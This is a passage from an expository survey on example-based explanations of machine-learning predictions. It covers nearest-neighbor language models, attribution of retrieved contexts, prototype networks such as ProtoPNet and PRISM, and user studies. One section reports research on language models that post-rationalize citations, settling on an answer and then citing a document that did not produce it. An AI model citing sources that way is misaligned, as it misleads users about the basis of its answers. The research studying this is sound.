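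Searches that start from a model's mistakes can miss spurious correlations, because a shortcut often gives the right answer. When X-rays match by their annotations, as in the Clever Hans example, a correct classification leaves no error to investigate. Shortcuts can also hide wrong labels. Suppose annotators labeled huskies in the snow as wolves, and the encoder groups pictures by their snowy backgrounds. The huskies' neighbors would then be wolves and other mislabeled huskies, so the vote would match the wrong label. Searching again with an encoder trained on different data might expose the error, unless that encoder also relies on the snow.

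## Language models that retrieve stored contexts

Each time a language model extends a text, it chooses from a fixed list of classes, much as a classifier does. Its classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary, and there can be 250,000 of them. *Generalization Through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) added a neighbor vote to this choice. Its model, kNN-LM, searches for stored passages that resemble the text so far and counts the token that followed each passage as a vote. It then mixes the result with the language model's own prediction, so a user can calculate how much of the output comes from the retrieved passages.

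### From stored contexts to a probability

The method needs a trained language model and a collection of text, which may be the text the model trained on. It has four steps:

1. Run the model over the collection. For each token, store the embedding of its context (the text before it) together with the token itself. These pairs form the datastore.
2. To continue a new text x, compute its embedding f(x) and find the k stored contexts whose embeddings hᵢ are closest. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024.
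3. Turn the distances into probabilities, where vᵢ is the token that followed context i and both sums cover only the retrieved contexts:

   p_kNN(y | x) = Σ_{i : vᵢ = y} exp(−‖hᵢ − f(x)‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖hⱼ − f(x)‖²)

4. Mix these with the model's own probabilities, p_LM:

   p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The developer tunes λ between 0 and 1, and 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Some later papers use λ for the model's share instead. Step 3 is the vote that DWAC uses, with tokens as labels and only the nearest 1,024 cases counted. The WikiText-103 datastore has 103 million entries, one for every token in the training text.

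### Dividing one prediction among its sources

In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a Wikipedia article describes an early rugby tour by a New Zealand team that Joseph Warbrick organized. The text breaks off after a remark that the team had made a significant impact on the, and the next word is "development". The model alone gave that word a probability of 0.124. The neighbors gave it 0.998. With λ = 0.25, the mixture is

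0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.2495 + 0.093 = 0.3425

If context i has vote weight aᵢ, its share of the probability of y is λaᵢ / p(y | x) when its token is y and zero otherwise.

| Source | Next token | Vote weight | Contribution to "development" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context about Warbrick's impact | development | 0.998 | 0.2495 | 73% |
| Context about a rugby club's impact | district | 0.00012 | 0 | 0% |
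| Context about a player's impact | game | 0.000034 | 0 | 0% |
| Context about a game series' impact | development | 0.00000092 | 0.0000002 | Under 0.0001% |
| The model itself | – | – | 0.093 | 27% |

All four retrieved contexts end in nearly the same words, but the one about the same man and tour as the query has almost all the weight in the vote. A user who saw only that context would know nearly everything the neighbors contributed.

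Other predictions are harder to summarize. For a text about an opera singer that ended at "Bizet's", the neighbors gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624 and the model gave it 0.167, for a mixture of 0.281. The model supplied 44.5% of the mixture probability, two contexts that Khandelwal and colleagues list supplied 37.7%, and unlisted neighbors supplied the remaining 17.7%. For a sentence about a mushroom, the four listed contexts had weights of 0.031, 0.029, 0.028 and 0.018 and four different next tokens. The strongest supplied about 60% of the probability of the right word, "develops", but that probability was only 0.013. A context's share of a token's probability therefore needs to appear beside the probability itself, or a weak guess can look well supported.

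### How λ limits the explanation

The neighbors' probabilities sum to 1 before mixing, so they supply exactly λ of the total output probability. At λ = 0.25, the other three quarters come from the model's weights, and no list of contexts can explain them. For a single token, the neighbors' share can be much higher, as with "development", or zero if no retrieved context ended in that token.

The limit also affects which token ends up most probable. Suppose all 1,024 neighbors vote for token B, but the model gives token A a higher probability. B's final probability is 0.25 plus three quarters of the model's probability for B, and A's is three quarters of the model's probability for A. A still ranks higher if the model's probability for A exceeds its probability for B by more than 1/3. If the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, for example, the final probabilities are 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B. At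 λ = 0.5 or above, no token can rank higher than one that all the neighbors vote for.

With λ fixed, the neighbors also have the same combined influence whether they are close or far away, because step 3 rescales their weights to sum to 1. If a developer deleted the Warbrick context, the remaining weights would increase to sum to 1 again, and those neighbors would still make up a quarter of the mixture, however little they had to do with the tour. Card and colleagues' solution for DWAC, showing the raw weights, would work here too.

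Many later versions divide each distance by a temperature τ before step 3. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes one for machine translation, which keeps a separate datastore for each translation direction. A higher temperature makes the votes more equal. In the rugby example, the Warbrick context weighs about 8,300 times as much as the next one in the table. At τ = 10 it would weigh only 2.5 times as much, and hundreds of other contexts could matter. The best temperature depends on the scale of the distances, so a developer who tunes it for accuracy also decides, perhaps without noticing, how many contexts an explanation must include.

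### Which predictions improve

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The kNN-LM lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, then a record. It also let a model use text it had never trained on. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59, and adding a datastore of 3 billion tokens lowered this to 13.73. Training the same design on all 3 billion tokens instead gave 15.17.

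Khandelwal and colleagues thought that the datastore helped most with rare patterns, such as facts and names. They chose examples where the neighbors had done much better than the model, so the examples could not show how often this happens. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested the claim with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and found nearly the reverse. When the right token appeared in the datastore up to about 100,000 times, the neighbors on average gave it a lower probability than the model did. The neighbors matched or beat the model only on more common tokens.

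The mixture is a weighted average, so the neighbors improve a prediction only when they give the right token a higher probability than the model does. The table shows averages for four tokens, with the mixture calculated at λ = 0.25.

| Token | Times in datastore | Neighbors | Model | Mixture | Searches that found the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 0.423 | 60% |
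| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 0.247 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 0.236 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 99% |

Nishida and colleagues attribute the failures to the search. For tokens that appeared fewer than ten times, more than half of the searches returned no context ending in the token, even with 1,024 neighbors. The stored contexts of a rare token are also scattered, and the nearest context to each usually ends in a different token. The compression that makes a huge datastore searchable also distorts the embeddings of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

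Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found that retrieval helps models recognize grammatical sentences that contain rare words. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which got the higher probability. With a datastore, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 41% to 70% on relative clauses containing rare words, and from 89% to 95% on clauses with common words. This can be true even if retrieval doesn't help models produce rare words, because the pairs test grammar. Retrieved sentences helped most when they had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence, and similar meaning alone did little. A reader who looks for a shared topic could therefore misjudge why a retrieved context was useful.

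### Answers that no stored context contains

Lower perplexity did not make models better at reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added datastores to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One datastore held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. On six tests that required knowledge and some inference, the datastores lowered the score in 35 of 36 comparisons, though usually by less than one point. They often helped slightly on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

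The mistakes show what a vote among next tokens cannot do. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, a model without a datastore correctly answered Tesco, but with a datastore it answered Asda, because a retrieved news story had used the phrase "supermarket giant" just before that name. Another question asked for the total of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The neighbors came from textbook passages that also led up to a number, such as a total completion time of 10, and the model answered 10 instead of 11. In Aamodt and Plaza's terms, the system reuses an old answer without revising it. The retrieved contexts are still useful evidence, because readers can see from them that the number came from a scheduling problem.

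Geng and colleagues also checked whether better retrieval would be enough by building datastores from the tests themselves, so that the right answer was always among the neighbors.

| Test | Model alone | With the answer always retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science, multiple choice) | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.1 | 49.9 |

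Scores rose a lot, but on two of the three tests the system still failed more than half the time. Even when the neighbors include the right answer, wrong answers among them or the model's own prediction can outweigh it. Geng and colleagues used an algorithm to find the λ that best predicted the right answers on OpenBookQA and HotpotQA with the ordinary Wikipedia datastore. It chose a value close to zero, which effectively turns retrieval off. They caution that larger models might behave differently. The models they tested are small and old by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the voting mechanism than about what language models can do.

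### Keeping risky text out of the weights

In Khandelwal and colleagues' main experiment, the datastore held the same text that trained the weights, so deleting a context from it would remove only part of that context's influence. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) used different text for each in *SILO Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters only on text with little legal risk, mostly public-domain legal documents and openly licensed code. They put copyrighted books, news and private emails only in the datastore, where an owner could have them removed.

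Without a datastore, SILO did poorly on kinds of text it had rarely trained on. Its perplexity averaged 19.0 over eight of them, compared with 11.3 for Pythia, a model of similar size trained on a much broader mix. Adding a datastore of matching text lowered SILO's perplexity to 12.0, closing about 90% of the gap. Min and colleagues built a separate datastore for each kind of text, so a single general one might do less well. Most of the remaining gap came from SILO's own predictions. Using Pythia's embeddings to search, instead of SILO's, helped only a little, which suggests that a model can find relevant passages in kinds of text it never trained on.

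Min and colleagues used the seven Harry Potter novels to test the effect of removing text from the datastore. They measured how well the system predicted each novel, first with the other six included and then with none of them.

| Setup | Average perplexity on the held-out novel |
|---|---|
| SILO, no datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO, datastore of books without Harry Potter | 16.5 |
| SILO, same datastore with the other six novels | 12.9 |
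| Pythia | 10.1 |

Removing the novels undid 80% of the datastore's benefit, so most of that benefit came from those particular books. The retrieved contexts were also easy to interpret. For a passage in the sixth novel about a mass breakout from Azkaban prison, the top match was a line from the fourth in which a character recalls being sent there. As with duplicate photographs, though, any remaining copy of the text, such as a quotation in a review, would still affect predictions.

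The SILO paper notes that some legal risk remains, because a company may still need permission to keep a copyrighted book in the datastore and the system could copy passages from it word for word. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes another way to make data removable, in which each owner trains a separate module on their own text. Removing a module from the combined model is guaranteed to remove the text it was trained on as well. But a module can only be removed whole, and it provides no list of retrieved contexts to show a user.

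### Copying whole spans from a source

A kNN-LM chooses one token at a time, and successive tokens may owe their probability to unrelated documents. This can make the text less fluent and leaves a user with a different set of sources for every word. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, addressed both problems with NEST, which copies longer spans. It works as follows:

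1. Retrieve 40 passages relevant to the prompt and build a small datastore from them.
2. At each step, find the nearest contexts and set λ according to how much closer the best match is than the worst one retrieved.
3. Choose a token from the mixture. If the neighbors have enough weight, also propose the words that follow that token in its source.
4. Keep the proposed words until the mixture finds one too unlikely, then choose a new token.

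The model's weight in step 2 is σ((r − α)/τ), where r is the nearest squared distance divided by the farthest, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the neighbors get 88% of the mixture when r = 0.1 and 12% when r = 0.5. The limit that λ places on the explanation therefore varies by token, and a system could report it for each one.

The table gives results for biographies written by three sizes of Llama 2. The factual score, out of 100, measures how accurate the statements in a biography are.

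| Model size (parameters) | Tokens copied | Average span (tokens) | Factual score, model alone | NEST | Passages placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 95.5% | 27.9 | 27.2 | 38.9 | 56.5 |
| 13 billion | 53.9% | 10.6 | 28.8 | 35.7 | 59.1 |
| 70 billion | 58.6% | 7.0 | 34.2 | 41.6 | 52.9 |

Placing the retrieved passages in the prompt made the biographies more accurate than NEST did at every model size, but it doesn't show where each word came from. Combining the two methods gave scores of 55.1 to 59.2, with 48.5% to 80.7% of the tokens copied, so tracing the sources reduced accuracy only slightly in that combination.

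NEST records the source of the words it copies, so its attribution is faithful about where they came from. The attribution is less complete about why NEST used them, because the model's own probabilities help decide whether a span survives step 4, and the model might have written the same words without the source. Copied statements can also be false, since the retrieved document can be wrong or irrelevant. The words that NEST did not copy, which were over 40% of the biographies from the largest model, have no source.

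### Crediting the words in a prompt

Most chatbots that search the web or a document collection use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives the retrieved passages as part of its prompt. The passages do not vote on the answer, so there are no vote weights to inspect. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the datastore of a kNN-LM to estimate which words in the prompt contributed to each word of the answer. It stores every token in the passages with an embedding of the text before it. For each token of the finished answer, it retrieves the nearest stored contexts and checks whether their tokens match it.

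They then divide the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Each stored token's share is the average change it makes when added, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. Suppose the answer contains "liver", and the three nearest contexts, from nearest to farthest, end in "liver", "kidney" and "liver". With k = 1, the vote is right whenever the nearest context added so far ends in "liver".

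| Stored token | Vote if all three are present | Effect of deleting it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| liver (nearest) | Decides | Vote becomes "kidney" | 5/6 |
| kidney | None | None | −1/6 |
| liver (farthest) | None | None | 1/3 |

The farthest token earns credit because it would give the right answer if the other two were missing. When Gemini read 50 labeled neighbors, removing one of two equally good cases would have shown no effect. Shapley values partly solve this problem by giving both cases credit.

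Paired with Llama 3, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of the marked words in answers to a set of 1,319 questions whose supporting passages people had marked. A method that compares the model's internal representations found 83.9%. These tests measure agreement with human judgments about which passage supports a word, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In a test closer to faithfulness, Xiao and colleagues had models summarize news articles, deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the summary's log probability fell. For Llama 3, deleting TokenShapley's sentences lowered it by 1.01, while deleting those chosen by a rival method, ContextCite, lowered it by 1.38.

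ContextCite has an advantage on this test because it removes random sentences and records how the model's probabilities change, which is also why it is more trustworthy about causes. TokenShapley is a kind of twin-system because it explains the answer with a nearest-neighbor vote that the language model does not use. The credit it assigns can therefore be exact for the vote but wrong for the model.

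### Documents cited after the answer

Unlike a context retrieved by a kNN-LM, a document cited in a chatbot's answer may have had no effect on the wording. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system in which a language model answers using retrieved passages, and a separate module then picks the documents that support the finished answer. The module cut the average number of documents shown from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers. The shorter list is easier to check, but a document that the module dropped was still in the prompt and may have influenced the answer.

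Language models that write their own citations can do something similar without saying so. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization, meaning that the model settles on an answer without regard to the documents and then looks for one that supports it. The researchers tested for this by taking statements that Command R+ had made with a citation and adding each to another document, such as a randomly chosen one. If the model then cited the altered document, they took this as a sign that it was matching text to a finished answer. They suspect that the behavior is common. The test is indirect, because a model that bases its answers on the documents could also cite a random one that now contains the right statement.

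In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an existing test of this kind and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than its base model, and one did slightly worse. This is to be expected because the reward depends only on the answer.

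A citation can fully support a correct answer without showing that the answer came from the cited document. As *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out, retrieved documents often overlap with a model's training data, and the output is the same whether a fact came from the document or from training. The paper proposes comparing the model's internal representations with and without the document, but this method does not prove the source of any single answer.

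A kNN-LM avoids part of this problem because it computes the two contributions separately. In the rugby example, 0.2495 of the probability of "development" came through the retrieved context and 0.093 through the weights. But the model had trained on the Warbrick passage, so some of that 0.093 may come from the same sentence. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes models that compute each prediction from learned prototypes tied to groups of training examples, with no datastore to search.

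## Retrieved cases compared with learned prototypes

A model can explain its predictions by examples without searching a memory of stored cases. It can learn a small set of prototypes, vectors that stand for typical examples or typical parts of them, and compare each input with them. The idea is older than deep learning. In learning vector quantization, which Rudin and colleagues describe, each class has one or more prototypes, and an input gets the class of the nearest one. Each training example moves its nearest prototype closer if their classes match and farther away if they don't.

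Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people classify things using prototypes or remembered cases. Prototype theories hold that someone who has seen many birds forms a summary of a typical bird and compares new animals with it. Exemplar theories hold that the person remembers individual birds and adds up the new animal's similarity to all of them, much as DWAC does. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort dot patterns, each made by moving the dots of a hidden original. The participants later sorted the originals well, although they had never seen them. This result fits a stored summary, but an exemplar theory can also explain it, because each original is close to many of the remembered patterns.

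### How a part-prototype network decides

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, presented ProtoPNet, a network whose prototypes stand for parts of images, such as a bird's head. They tested it mainly on the 200 bird species in CUB. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a 7×7 grid of patch embeddings.
2. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to every patch embedding and converts it to a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The 49 scores form a similarity map, which can be drawn over the photograph.
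3. The network keeps only the highest score in each map.
4. A linear layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up, giving one total per class.

Suppose there are only two species with two prototypes each, and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
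| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, clay-colored sparrow wins 6.3 to 4.5. The user can see that the head decided the result and that the wing favored the other species. The real network has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

Training has three stages, which a developer can repeat. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, pulling at least one patch of each image toward a prototype of the image's class and pushing every patch away from the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest patch from a training image of the same class. The third adjusts only the linear layer, pushing the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own toward zero so that few predictions depend on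 a bird not looking like some other species.

Snapping the prototypes changes the scores and could therefore change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of nearly 14 points. In one of their examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against its prototype and the wing scored 4.4, so the guarantee covers only predictions that win by a wide margin.

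On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary network with the same encoder design to 2.9 points above it, depending on the encoder. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%.

### Retrieval and prototypes side by side

The table compares ProtoPNet with a k-NN classifier on a fixed encoder.

| | k-NN classifier | ProtoPNet |
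|---|---|---|
| What chooses the examples | A search, for each new input | Training, once for all inputs |
| What the input is compared with | Whole cases | Parts of images |
| Number of examples | k voters from the whole memory | Usually ten per class |
| Role of the example's label | It is the vote | It ties the prototype to a class, and a learned weight sets how much the match counts |
| Storage for ImageNet | About 2 GB of embeddings | About 15 MB of prototypes and up to 40 MB of weights |
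| Adding a class | Store some labeled cases | Train new prototypes and weights |
| Removing a photograph | Delete its embedding | Retrain, even if no prototype came from it |

The k-NN storage figure comes from the memory that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues built. The ProtoPNet figures assume ten prototypes per class with embeddings of the same length.

Many systems fall between retrieved cases and learned prototypes. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) treats k-NN as prototype learning with an unlimited number of prototypes. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) chooses a small set of prototypes for each class and classifies by the nearest one. Wang and Sabuncu's memory of one real image per class is a similar compromise. Comparing parts doesn't require learned prototypes, since patch re-ranking compares parts of retrieved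 images.

Rudin and colleagues give two reasons to prefer prototypes. Searching a large memory can be slow, and an input's nearest neighbors may be poor representatives of their class. Fast search software has weakened the first reason. How much the second matters depends on the user's question. Someone learning what a clay-colored sparrow looks like needs a typical example, but someone checking the classification of an odd-looking sparrow may learn more from another odd-looking sparrow.

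Neither method is clearly more accurate. k-NN trails a linear probe by about three points on the best encoders, and ProtoPNet trailed ordinary networks by up to 3.5 points. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models in *This looks like what?* (2025) and concluded that the models are not yet competitive with ordinary networks in accuracy. They also report that training involves many settings and several stages, and that repeated runs find different prototypes. A k-NN classifier with a fixed encoder and exact search returns the same neighbors every time.

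### What the displayed patch stands for

A retrieval-based classifier computes its vote directly from the retrieved cases. ProtoPNet computes its score from learned vectors and shows the user a training patch to represent each one. Snapping makes the patch an exact substitute within the network by setting the vector equal to the patch's embedding. The two remain equal after the last snap because the final stage of training does not change the encoder. Without snapping, the nearest training patch only approximates the vector, and the approximation gets worse as the distance between them grows.

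Even with snapping, the picture of a prototype can be misleading. ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the training image and shows the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of values. But the embedding also depends on pixels outside that rectangle, a problem that Sacha and colleagues measure.

The two methods differ more when an example is deleted. If a photographer withdraws the picture behind the clay-colored head, a k-NN classifier with an independently trained encoder loses only one possible vote. In ProtoPNet, the prototype vector remains after the picture is deleted. A developer can remove the prototype or project it onto a patch from another image, but the withdrawn picture also helped train the encoder and the other prototypes. Many images shaped the prototype vector, and the displayed patch was only the closest one to it, so the patch doesn't identify all the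 data behind the score.

Both methods rely on similarity between embeddings, which may not match what people see. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that JPEG compression can sharply lower ProtoPNet's similarity scores, although the patches still look alike to a person. Elhadri and colleagues describe the opposite error in a related network, which gave scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to pairs that may look unalike to people. *This Looks Like Those* shows several training patches for each prototype, so the user can look for what they share and see more clearly why a patch matched.

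### Inspecting the whole model in advance

The best argument for prototypes is that a person can review them before anyone uses the model. Poché and colleagues classify similar examples as explanations of a single decision and prototypes as explanations of the model's general behavior. Nauta (2023) argues in *PIP-Net* that a user can interpret the model by inspecting only the prototypes and their links to the classes. PIP-Net allows no negative weights, so each class has a scoring sheet on which parts found in the image can only add points.

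Reviewing learned prototypes can catch shortcuts. Elhadri and colleagues show that a PIP-Net trained on images of skin lesions learned a prototype for colored patches, which appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. A doctor looking through the prototypes could notice this before the model was used on patients. With a k-NN classifier, the same shortcut might stay hidden until someone submitted a picture with a colored patch and examined the neighbors.

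Prototypes also make this kind of error easier to correct. If thousands of stored pictures contain colored patches, deleting a few will not help a k-NN classifier, but a developer can remove one prototype and change every prediction that used it. ProtoPDebug lets people flag misleading prototypes and penalizes the network for learning them again. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such feedback can lower accuracy when useful features don't match people's intuition.

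At 30 seconds each, reviewing ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes would take about 17 hours, which is feasible, unlike reviewing 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. The review would still be incomplete, because the reviewer would see only what the prototypes look like and not which future inputs will match them. A prototype that shows a bird's head might also respond strongly to a leaf. To find that out, a developer would have to run the model on many images, as with k-NN.

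### Replacing the prototypes with every case

The strongest argument for retrieval is that a few prototypes cannot represent a varied class. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, tested this on spikes in EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), which help doctors diagnose epilepsy. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote this paper, the ProtoPNet paper and the argument for prototypes above.

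One study used 16,499 one-second recordings, each labeled with the share of eight specialists who saw a spike in it. The researchers first trained a ProtoPNet whose prototypes were whole recordings. They then kept the trained encoder and similarity measure but replaced the prototypes with all 12,411 training recordings. For each new recording, the model predicted the average label of the ten most similar training recordings.

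Four neurologists and a trainee specialist also looked at 100 test recordings and ranked four possible matches for each by similarity, without knowing where the matches came from. In the table, R² measures how well the output predicts the share of specialists who saw a spike, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Source of the match | Accuracy | R² | Ranked most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prototypes | 80.24% | 0.207 | 5% |
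| Every training case, same encoder | 81.15% | 0.529 | 47% |
| Deep k-NN with a separately trained encoder | 77.16% | 0.341 | 37% |
| Random recording with the same label | – | – | 10% |

Accuracy improved slightly, but R² improved a lot, probably in part because averaging ten neighbors' labels gives a result on the same scale as the specialists' votes. The experts chose the prototypes' matches even less often than random recordings with the right label. Tang and colleagues think the prototypes did poorly because spikes vary so much. A search through 12,411 recordings also has far more chances to find a close match than a set of prototypes does.

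The ranking measures plausibility, and the researchers used only recordings that at least three quarters of the specialists had marked. But the experiment is unusually direct because the two systems in the first two rows share an encoder. The new classifier beat the deep k-NN by four points, and its accuracy was 81.09% without its hand-designed features and channel weighting, so the advantage probably came from training with prototypes. This suggests that prototypes are useful during training even if they are discarded afterward.

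### Neighbors described by their parts

Another way to combine the methods is to keep the prototypes and replace the linear layer with a vote. Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023) do this with ProtoKNN in *This Looks Like It Rather Than That*. According to Tang and colleagues, it runs a k-NN search on each image's list of similarities to the prototypes.

In the sparrow example, the input's list is (3.9, 2.4, 1.5, 3.0). Suppose the memory holds a clay-colored sparrow at (3.7, 2.6, 1.2, 2.8) and a Brewer's sparrow at (1.3, 2.9, 3.8, 3.1). The straight-line distance from the input is 0.5 to the first and 3.5 to the second, and the second is farther almost entirely because of the two head scores. A user can therefore see which parts made a case similar, which the unnamed coordinates of an ordinary embedding don't show. The explanation is only as good as the prototypes, since the user still has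 to work out what each one responds to.

The vote can also handle classes that were missing from training, which ProtoPNet's linear layer cannot. Ukai and colleagues designed ProtoKNN partly for this purpose and report results competitive with a leading method. In *Toward Faithful Case-Based Reasoning Through Learning Prototypes in a Nearest Neighbor-Friendly Space*, Davoudi (2022) combines the methods the other way around, using a nearest-neighbor rule to train the encoder and then learning prototypes among its embeddings.

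### Prototypes inside a language model

A language model poses a harder problem, because many different tokens could plausibly follow each context. *Prototype Language Models* presents a design called PRISM. For each context, PRISM compares the embedding z with thousands of prototypes by cosine similarity and keeps the few most similar. It then splits z into a weighted sum of those prototypes and a remainder r, called the residual:

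z = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ + r

Here pᵢ is a prototype and aᵢ its similarity to z. The model's last layer multiplies z by a matrix W to get a score for every token. Because multiplication distributes over a sum, each prototype adds its own share:

scores = Σᵢ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

In one example, a children's story breaks off after saying that a broken thing can be fixed with "a little". One prototype, associated with common phrases, raised the score of "bit" as the next word. Another raised the scores of "help" and "fix", and a third raised those of "love" and "care".

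PRISM's training pulls each prototype toward its nearest training context and each context toward its nearest prototype. It does not set a prototype equal to a single context, because a stored context has only one next token and a prototype has to represent a range of plausible ones. In a small model trained on children's stories, this training raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest context from 0.18 to 0.99 and barely affected the quality of the predictions. The contexts shown for a prototype therefore closely approximate its vector, but unlike a kNN-LM, PRISM does not count the tokens that followed them as votes for the next token.

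The residual limits the explanation much as λ does in a kNN-LM. In the small model, with 16 active prototypes per token, removing the residual raised perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6. Removing the prototypes instead raised it far more, so the prediction depends mostly on them, but a user who reads only the prototypes misses a substantial part of its basis. With 64 active prototypes, removing the residual raised perplexity only to about 4.2, but the list was four times as long and its entries were less specific to the predicted token.

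The researchers compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same design, each trained on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

| Parameters and training text | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23 | 42.91 | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20 | 44.88 | 17.83 | 20.22 |
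| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35 | 45.22 | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89 | 48.95 | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.67 | 47.32 | 15.50 | 17.90 |

PRISM is never more than 2.35 points behind the ordinary model in accuracy, but its perplexity is higher in every row. On Nemotron-CC, it needed 50 billion tokens to match the accuracy the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. All of these models are very small by current standards.

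The largest version has 16,384 prototypes, which would take a person about 137 hours to review at 30 seconds each. The researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, label each prototype, so reviewing them in advance depends partly on those labels being accurate. They also used a keyword filter to find 86 prototypes linked to sexual content and suppressed them while the model wrote. The average sexual content score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and text quality did not change. Suppression changes the model's behavior but does not unlearn any data, because the texts behind those prototypes still shaped the weights.

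Prototypes also make it faster to estimate which training texts influenced an output. PRISM can store a short record of the prototypes that each training token activated and compare a new output with those records. On a model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, a standard way to approximate influence functions. Without the stored records, the same calculation was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC.

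The two methods' rankings of training texts overlapped substantially, but the researchers don't treat EK-FAC as ground truth, and they did not check the rankings by retraining the model without the top-ranked texts. The estimate also covers only influence through the prototypes at the output. The stored records don't measure how a training text shaped the layers that determine which prototypes become active.

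## What people do with retrieved cases

A person who sees retrieved cases usually has to decide whether to accept the output, and the cases may not help with that decision even when they completely determine the output. Researchers test this by showing people a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many each person judges correctly. Classical case-based systems were rarely tested this way, since the few user studies of them mostly measured how convincing or useful people found a case.

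### Neighbors compared with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 lay people online. Each person looked at a photograph with the label and confidence score given by the network ResNet-34, then said whether the label was right. One group saw nothing more. Three groups also saw a heatmap highlighting part of the photograph. Two of the heatmap methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, marked the regions that mattered to the network's prediction, and the third marked the most conspicuous object without using the network. The last group also saw the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's embeddings. The network had classified the photograph without using these images, as in a twin-system.

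The network labeled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial examples, which it also got wrong, so a person who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%.

| Shown with the label and score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
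| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

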